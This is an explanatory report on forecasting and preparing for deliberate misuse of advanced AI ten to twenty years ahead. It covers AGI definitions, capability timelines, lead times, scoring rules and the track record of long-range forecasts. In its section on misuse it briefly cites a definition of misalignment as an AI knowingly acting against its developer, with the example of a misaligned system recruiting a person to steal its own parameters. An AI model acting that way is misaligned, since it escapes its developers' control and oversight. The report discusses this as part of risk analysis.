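# Forecasting and preparing for harms from misuse of advanced AI ten to twenty years ahead

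## What would it mean to forecast and prepare for AI misuse ten to twenty years ahead?

Long-range forecasting of AI misuse means trying to judge, a decade or more in advance, how people might use artificial intelligence (AI) to do deliberate harm. Governments and other institutions want these forecasts to help them decide which protective work to begin now, because some of it takes years to finish. The field is young and borrows most of its methods from technology forecasting and defence planning.

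A horizon is how far into the future an assessment or plan reaches. Counted from December 2026, a horizon of ten to twenty years covers 2036 to 2046. That is a very long time in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that four laboratories each released a major model within 25 days in late 2025, and that each model briefly led the rankings. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked it. Ten to twenty years is a short time, though, for building laboratories and training their staff.

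### AGI and misuse

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Sarma and colleagues use nearly the same definition, and so does OpenAI, whose charter refers to "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

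Other researchers define AGI differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines it as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Forecast dates depend a good deal on the definition. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Published dates for AGI now range from "already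 here" to the middle of the century and beyond.

The claim that AGI is already here is recent. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. But Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), writes that machines met some older definitions of AGI several years ago.

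People planning for misuse can set aside much of the debate over AGI. An AI system may become good enough at one dangerous task long before it is good at most work, so Sarma and colleagues expect that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any definition. The date of AGI is therefore a poor guide to when someone could use AI to cause a particular kind of harm.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Shah and colleagues distinguish it from other dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user does, while in misalignment the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. A mistake involves no bad intent, as in their example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line it did not know needed maintenance. They also separate out structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems and which no single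 one of them could have prevented. Real cases can combine these categories, for example if a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help steal its own parameters.

Their definition of misuse also requires that the user act against the developer's wishes. That condition suits a company worried about its customers, but it is too narrow for a twenty-year horizon, because a hostile government could train its own model, and a criminal group can already alter an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can run and change it. Bengio and colleagues define "malicious use" without this condition, so their definition fits a long horizon better.

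### What AI can do in December 2026

A forecast for 2036 is useful only if it looks beyond the abilities of 2026, so it needs to start by stating what those abilities are. OpenAI says that one of its internal models produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified the proof. The AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Models now also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to OpenAI, Astra fills in online forms, updates customer records, and installs and tests software by operating the screen as a person would.

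Whole jobs are harder for AI models. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's regular work and marked the results by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65% of the marks in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, still fell short of what Epoch expects from an employee. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick has called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz, 2026). "Jagged" is about right, because the model is brilliant at some things and unreliable at others that look easier.

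The tools for tracking all this are becoming less reliable. One of the most useful is the time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, which tests AI agents, times human experts on mostly software tasks, then estimates how long a task can take them before an AI's chance of success drops to half. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

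Misuse is also well under way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) says that criminal misuse has already done real harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues document scams, blackmail and sexual imagery made without consent, and cite companies' findings that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Predicting that AI-assisted fraud will occur in 2040 therefore adds little, because it already happens.

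### Capability, use and harm

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that are often confused: the first existence of a capability, usually inside the company that developed it; its deployment in widely used products; and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. For misuse, the effect to forecast is harm, so a forecaster has to say whether a date refers to when some AI system can first do the dangerous thing, when many people can get it to, or when somebody is hurt.

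The gaps between these dates vary greatly. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Misuse can also come before wide adoption. A technology must spread widely before it can upset a labour market, but an attack needs only one group with access, so an insider or a thief could do serious damage with a model that its developer has never released. Conversely, millions of people may have a capability for years without anyone putting it to its worst use, because attackers also need materials, practical skill and a motive.

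A model's uplift to an attacker is how much it improves that person's ability to do a task, compared with the same person working without it. A model's high score on a biology exam does not show how much uplift it gives. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The precaution was sensible, but failing to rule out a capability is only weak evidence that a model has it, and it provides no date or probability for an attack.

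The adaptation buffer is the time between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability. Its length depends heavily on open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw a model's parameters after publishing them. On common benchmarks, the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by roughly three to twelve months, depending on the capability.

### Lead time

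Lead time is the time from deciding on a protective measure to having it working at scale. Suppose a government wants a network of laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar disease within days, and the network takes eight years to build and staff. The network helps only if it is working before the harm begins, so the government has to decide to build it at least eight years earlier.

| Decision | Network working | If harm begins in 2033 | If harm begins in 2038 | If harm begins in 2043 |
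|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2035 | 2 years late | 3 years early | 8 years early |
| 2032 | 2040 | 7 years late | 2 years late | 3 years early |
| 2036 | 2044 | 11 years late | 6 years late | 1 year late |

Now suppose the government waits until it sees the capability. With an adaptation buffer of one year, the network opens seven years after the capability becomes widely available. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. Shah and colleagues favor preparing early, at least for severe harms, because they think such harms are too serious to let happen before deciding how to prevent them.

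Agreeing beforehand on a signpost, an observable sign that a plan should be changed, can ease the dilemma. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI systems that automate more than half of AI research. But a signpost may still come too late for some measures. Two years' warning before the harm is ample for a measure that takes six months, such as restricting who may use a model. It is perhaps enough to hire more staff for existing laboratories, but far too little to start building new ones.

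Misuse may cause harm more than once, though the table treats it as a single event. A network that opens two years after the first attack is less useful than one that opens before it, but it still protects people from later attacks.

A planner needs to know only roughly how likely the harm is to begin before or after a planned network opens, not the exact year, though even that rough chance is hard to estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the harm begins before 2035, a 40% chance that it begins between the start of 2035 and the start of 2046, and a 30% chance that it comes later or never. A network that opens at the start of 2035 would be in time for the whole middle period. If the opening slips to the start of 2040, the network would be in time for only the last six of those eleven years. If the 40% is spread evenly over the period, the chance that the harm begins in those six years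 is about 22%.

### How forecasts are judged

The usual way to mark a probability forecast is the Brier score. Once the outcome is known, count it as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between that number and the stated probability, and square it. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event 10% and then sees it happen scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. Had it not happened, the score would have been 0.01. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments add the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

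A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should occur. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a useful forecast. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but their forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. The Brier score rewards calibration, and it also rewards forecasters for moving away from the average when they have good reason to.

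That average is a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, and most careful forecasts start from one. If some type of attack occurred in two of the past twenty years, 10% a year is a fair first guess, which implies a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of at least one such year in the next twenty. This calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, but a new AI capability may change them, and the worst harms may have no past cases to count.

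Forecasting skill is also hard to measure when events are rare. If each of many events has a true 10% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 10% will average a Brier score of 0.090 (lower is better). One who says 1%, understating the danger tenfold, will average 0.098. It would take roughly 180 independent questions of this sort to distinguish this difference from chance by two standard errors, and nobody will have 180 resolved questions about AI-enabled catastrophes.

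This is why there is interest in people who have proved themselves on other subjects. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The name comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who entered teams of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored in the 2010s, and picked out roughly the top 2%. Most of the questions resolved within about a year, because forecasters improve through feedback and organisers need results to rank them. A question about 2046 can't be scored until then. The record therefore shows skill at short range, but not whether that skill extends to twenty years. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to establish anyone's calibration.

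Even a well-calibrated forecast may not help with a decision. Sarma and colleagues observe that telling an official an event has a 20% chance gives them little idea whether a given policy would change it. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give a probability on the assumption that something else happens first, such as 20% if governments do nothing and 12% if they build the laboratories. But only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored. Governments may also be most likely to build laboratories when they are already alarmed, in which case the two figures partly reflect how dangerous the world has become rather than the effect of the laboratories.

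### Known odds and deep uncertainty

A life insurer faces risk with known odds. It cannot predict which customers will die next year, but it can predict quite accurately how many will, because it has long records of a process that changes slowly. Under deep uncertainty, by contrast, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them.

Much of AI misuse ten to twenty years ahead belongs in the second category. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. They disagree partly about whether larger versions of present methods will be enough for AGI or whether it needs some fundamentally new idea, which is a dispute about the model itself. Even for 2030, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will have levelled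 off, kept its pace or sped up dramatically. A misuse forecast for 2040 is subject to the same uncertainty and also depends on the intentions of people who may still be at school.

Averaging can still produce a single number when experts disagree. If one gives a catastrophe a 2% chance and another gives it 40%, the average is 21%. Some decision theorists would defend using that figure, because any spending decision implies some odds and it is better to state them. But neither expert believes 21%, and the average would have been different if the organisers had invited someone else. An official who has to commit money for eight years based on such a figure has reason to look for robust measures, which do acceptably well across many possible futures, though they may not be the best in any. Many of these aim at resilience, a society's capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm when the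 safeguards on AI models fail. The laboratory network would be a candidate because it would also detect natural epidemics, so it would be useful whether the 2% or the 40% was closer to the truth.

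## How accurate have forecasts ten or more years ahead been?

Nobody has a good general estimate of how accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead have been, mostly because few of the people who made them left anything that others could score. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasts of that length and found a few studies that had scored large collections of them. He thought all the studies had serious flaws and commissioned a new one, which also turned out to be hard to learn from. A forecast of AI misuse written today could easily be just as hard to score.

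### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Vague wording is the most common problem in judging old forecasts. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether the early internet fulfilled it depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. Another forecast from the same year was that weather forecasts would be reliable by 1988, but it gave no standard of reliability. By contrast, anyone can check the 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 against a population estimate.

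Even a precise forecast can't be checked without reliable data. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources for the true figure, but the two disagreed substantially and one started at age 15. Secrecy can also make forecasts hard to check. In a talk summarised by Long Now (2015), Philip Tetlock gave a 70% chance that American national intelligence estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities in ten years' time as they had in 2005. Most of those estimates are classified, so outsiders can't count the probabilities. Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks would often be hard to check too, because victims and governments tend to keep attacks quiet.

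Most old forecasts also came without probabilities, so nobody can tell how well calibrated the forecasters were. A forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated if she was 50% confident in each forecast, but badly overconfident if she was 90% confident.

Measuring a forecaster's skill also requires a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a random guess. A forecast made today that world population will exceed 5 billion in ten years would be correct but would show no skill. Tetlock's early tournaments allowed for such a comparison. If a question asks whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same, a random guesser is right a third of the time. Muehlhauser rarely found a similar baseline in long-range exercises. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the results, so the forecasters had little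 reason to be careful.

Hardly anyone had measured the accuracy of long-range forecasts, so this doesn't mean that they fail. The superforecasters' record could not show how accurate forecasts are over ten years, since most of their questions ran for one to six months. Muehlhauser found one encouraging sign in that record. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did clearly better, and about as well as they did at 125 days. He thought this was compatible with a slow decline in accuracy beyond a year, though a year is still far short of ten.

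### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

Better evidence came from forecasts that Tetlock had collected decades earlier, as a sideline to his main study of political experts. The last of the 25-year questions came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the forecasts.

Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997 there were 34, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in borders and secession. The others were highly educated generalists. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, confirmed by at least one verifiable test explosion. These were plausible candidates such as Pakistan, Iran and Brazil, plus one entry for any terrorist or other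 non-state group. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions on whether a region would secede from a particular country or a particular boundary would move.

The answers were rough because people spent about a minute on each country and could choose only probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Someone who thought a risk was 3% had to answer zero, and 65% of all the answers were zero.

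Three of the candidates became declared nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, these three countries account for five of the 42 answers at 25 years (12%). Nine of the 40 border questions (23%) ended in a change. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
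|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The base-rate row is harder to beat than it looks because it uses the rate at which the events actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear specialists still beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for generalists. Greater pessimism does not explain the specialists' advantage. When they put a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues,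 2024) breaks the forecasts down by country and shows that specialists were more worried than generalists about North Korea and less worried about Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. The specialists' worst miss was Iran, at 52%.

The specialists were no better than the generalists at forecasting border changes. They gave an average probability of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, slightly lower than the generalists' 41%.

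The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everybody knows them. That may explain why it helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, since building a bomb takes the same few steps everywhere, while borders move for many local reasons. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, offers a similar explanation: a well-informed newspaper reader will misjudge how technically difficult it is to make a nuclear weapon, but can follow a border dispute fairly well.

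The result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, though every "yes" comes from the same three countries. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They also found that people who saw a risk of 10% or more in the first five years usually raised it too little for the longer periods; a steady 10% risk every five years comes to 41% over 25 years. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, probably because much of the disagreement at that range was noise.

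### Why slow change helps, and why AI misuse is different

Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They wanted changes that were rare but still frequent enough to score, which they defined as occurring in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. The causes also develop slowly and are often visible. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs engineers, money, special facilities and leaders willing to accept sanctions, and a specialist in 1997 could already see which countries had most of these. One participant wrote that year that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs the next year, and North Korea tested one nine years after the forecast.

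AI misuse has few of these features. The technology changes within months. A small group with an open-weight model leaves much less for outsiders to see than a nuclear programme does, so nobody can list 21 suspects and watch them. Past rates are also a poor guide. Misuse probably resembles the border questions more than the nuclear ones, because it can come about in many ways and most of them depend on local circumstances. Forecasters might do reasonably well on the factors that change slowly, such as the time it takes to train laboratory staff.

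### Accuracy at different horizons

Public forecasting websites have far more forecasts than Tetlock collected, but these forecasts cover shorter periods. In a 2021 analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon collected 47,548 predictions by 1,846 people from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record and judge their own predictions.

| Time from prediction to outcome | Predictions | Average Brier score |
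|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

Predictions seemed to be more accurate the further ahead they looked, probably because users picked their own questions and the long-range ones were different and easier. Many of these questions were about whether a particular event would happen, and over long periods such events happened less often than users expected. Dillon fitted a rough correction for predictions of more than five years, which turns a stated 80% into about 58%. It also turns 10% into a negative number, so it isn't fit to use as it stands, but it does show that users' probabilities tended to be too high.

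On Metaculus, a forecasting site with stricter rules for settling questions, forecasts were less accurate at longer range, as one would expect. Over 798 questions, its users' combined forecast scored 0.151 when the answer was less than a year away and about 0.17 at longer range. Few of these questions had run for more than five years, and PredictionBook's records went back only 13 years, so neither site had any resolved twenty-year forecasts.

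### The dispute over past futurists

Some people have looked instead at writers who speculated about the distant future. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, thinks their record is decent. He had a stake in the answer because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He commissioned Arb Research to find and score the predictions in about a third of the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Nearly all the predictions it found were for thirty or more years ahead.

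Asimov was right on 23 of 52 predictions (44%), Clarke on 129 of 277 (47%) and Heinlein on 19 of 60 (32%), excluding ambiguous cases. If the ambiguous cases count as misses, the figures drop to 35%, 40% and 28%. Some of the correct predictions are impressive, such as Asimov's in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got one of his 17 difficult predictions right.

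Karnofsky argues that these forecasts were casual remarks, and that if they did this well, careful forecasts about AI are worth considering. He sees the same pattern in *The Year 2000*, a work of futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in which about 45% of the forecasts came true. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90–95% sure of their forecasts, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser can both be right, because a person can have interesting and fairly accurate ideas about the future and still be far too sure of them.

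The software engineer Dan Luu disagrees with the favourable reading. He used a Wikipedia list of futurists to avoid selecting only successful ones, and found that none of those he could score was right more than 10% of the time. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% on a list of predictions for which an admirer had claimed 86% accuracy. Luu blames vague claims, shallow knowledge and a habit of counting only the successful predictions. The people he thinks did better knew their subject in depth and reviewed their mistakes, which fits the nuclear result. But he chose them from memory, and the best-documented of them made only nine predictions, mostly for five to ten years ahead.

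Part of the disagreement comes from how predictions are scored. Another assessment that Karnofsky cites found about as many true predictions as false ones among those Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009, though false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one in his predictions for 2019. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had a language model rescore predictions from one Asimov article using Arb's rules. Even after he adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's, the model gave the same score as Arb on seven of ten predictions.

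Calling the record "fine" seems too generous when it has no probabilities and no baseline, though Luu's percentages have the same gaps. Hit rates pose another problem for someone planning against misuse, because they cover only what the writer thought to predict, and an attack that nobody predicted doesn't lower anyone's score.

### Why "nothing will change" scores well

In 1997 the generalists gave Pakistan an average 38% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within five years, and it did so the following year. But across all the five-year nuclear questions they scored 0.03, slightly worse than the 0.02 for answering "no" every time. Someone who always answers "no" scores well on rare events because they are seldom wrong, but they give no warning of the events that do happen.

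A hypothetical government faces 100 possible threats, five of which will happen in the next fifteen years. Preparing for a threat costs 1 unit and prevents all its harm, while each unprepared threat that happens does 50 units of harm. Preparing is therefore worthwhile for any threat with more than a 2% chance of happening. One adviser gives every threat a 0% chance. A second gives 40% to ten threats, four of which happen, and 1% to the other ninety, one of which happens. A third is alarmed and gives every threat 30%.

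| Adviser | Brier score | Threats prepared for | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing will change" | 0.050 | 0 | 250 |
| Selective | 0.034 | 10 | 60 |
| Alarmed | 0.110 | 100 | 100 |

The alarmed adviser's score is more than twice as bad as that of the adviser who expects no change, but following the alarmed adviser costs less than half as much. The selective adviser has the best score and the lowest cost, although the gap in scores is small compared with the gap in costs. These costs are invented, and the alarmed adviser would look worse if preparation were more expensive or less effective.

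One rare event can change which group of forecasters scores better. The nuclear specialists also put the chance of nuclear war over ten years at 5%, while generalists put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists a better 0.73. They suggest logarithmic scoring for such questions. It takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave 1% to an event that occurs scores 4.6, twice as bad as the 2.3 for someone who gave 10%. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81.

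However, a different scoring rule cannot make up for a lack of events to score. The essayist and risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his colleagues argue that forecasting tournaments reveal little about extreme risks. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) accept much of this criticism. Their tournaments used questions that experts had judged 10% to 90% likely, and they expect the benefits of training and selecting forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. But they argue that no government can prepare for every threat somebody imagines, and that choosing among threats means judging some more likely than others, even if nobody writes down the probabilities. When to act is a separate question that depends on values. By their rough figures for superforecasters, a government that wants to catch 84% of events must accept false alarms on 50% of non-events, and one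 that wants to catch 99% must accept them on 90%.

### Which claims last ten years

Predictions about what technology will be able to do have proved right more often than predictions about what people will do with it. Asimov was right on 11 of his 15 clear predictions about technical capability, but on only 12 of the other 37, which concerned the economy or culture. Clarke was right on 51% of his capability predictions and 40% of the others, and Heinlein on 41% and 19%. The essay *Futurism's Track Record*, which draws on many old technology predictions, similarly suggests that futurists judged what was feasible far better than informed opinion of their day, but were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to foresee social consequences. This record gives some support to forecasts that AI will eventually be able to do a particular dangerous task, but much less to forecasts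 of the year it will happen or how much harm will follow.

Specialists can also sometimes narrow a list of candidates when the requirements are few and visible. In AI, they might be able to narrow down which governments could train their own leading model, because the chips and power supplies are hard to hide, but they would not be able to do the same for which small group will misuse one.

Conditional forecasts are harder to judge. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability if the NATO alliance dissolved. NATO grew instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate, but it would be fairer to call it untested. Planners can still use such a forecast to decide what to watch.

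Precise probabilities for unprecedented harms have the least support. Nothing in the record of long-range forecasting shows that people can tell a 4% chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe by 2040 from a 1% or 10% chance. The imaginary government above, with its 2% threshold for preparing, would prepare at 4% or 10% but not at 1%.

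## How well have forecasts of AI progress held up?

Most forecasts of AI progress that have come due were underestimates. Nearly all of them looked only a few years ahead, so they are weak evidence about 2040. The underestimates go back at least to 2021, when the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt hired forecasters to predict AI models' scores on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalls that a year later the scores were higher than almost anything the forecasters had thought likely. He and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

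### The tournament of 2022

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. Some questions were about the next few years and others about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

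By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the institute scored the answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Its article *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
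|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four mistakes are closer to a single mistake, because all four results depended on how quickly language models would improve. Anyone who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong.

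The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but this may be because specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field, which helps when the field moves fast, rather than because they understood AI better. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, and the experts were further off. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

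Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rules suit such questions. On the AI benchmarks, assuming no change would have failed badly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

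The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust, but people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risks by 2100. Short-run accuracy therefore hasn't settled the disagreement about those risks so far. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. With only 38 questions, the institute could have missed a weak correlation. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

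### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, the panellists give low, middle and high estimates, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Many of the questions will resolve within a few years, so LEAP should gradually build the kind of record that AI forecasting has lacked.

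One of its long-range questions has already resolved. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. A quarter of the experts gave it more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Sarma and colleagues leave out "substantially assist" when they report these figures, which makes the forecasts look bolder than they were. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about fourteen years before the deadline.

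That correct forecast covers only one question, so it shows very little about calibration. An expert who said 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 on it, one who said 60% gets 0.16, and one who said 30% gets 0.49. But the result favours the expert who said 81% over the one who said 30% by odds of only 2.7 to 1.

The early date is more informative. If the yearly chance were constant, a 60% chance over fifteen years would mean about 6% a year, and a solution by September 2026 would have been about 7% likely. Most of the experts probably expected the yearly chance to grow as AI improved, so they would have thought a solution by that date even less likely. This is a rough inference because the question did not ask for a year, but it suggests that the median expert expected slower progress.

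AI progress also outpaced several of LEAP's benchmark forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the report that this meant five problems out of 15, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest. The median expert also expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a harder tier in 2026.

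In spring 2026 the institute asked about METR's time horizon, this time for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

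### Were all the forecasts too slow?

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for 2025 with the results on five benchmarks. The median forecast was basically right on two of them, including FrontierMath, and fairly close on two more. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills and the most relevant of the five to planning against misuse. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought that AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a test of hacking ability.

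These forecasters were predicting FrontierMath results less than a year ahead, while LEAP's experts were predicting five years ahead, and AI passed their figure in about one year. The comparison is loose because the two groups differ, but it fits the explanation that people can extend a fast trend for a year and are reluctant to believe where it would lead after five.

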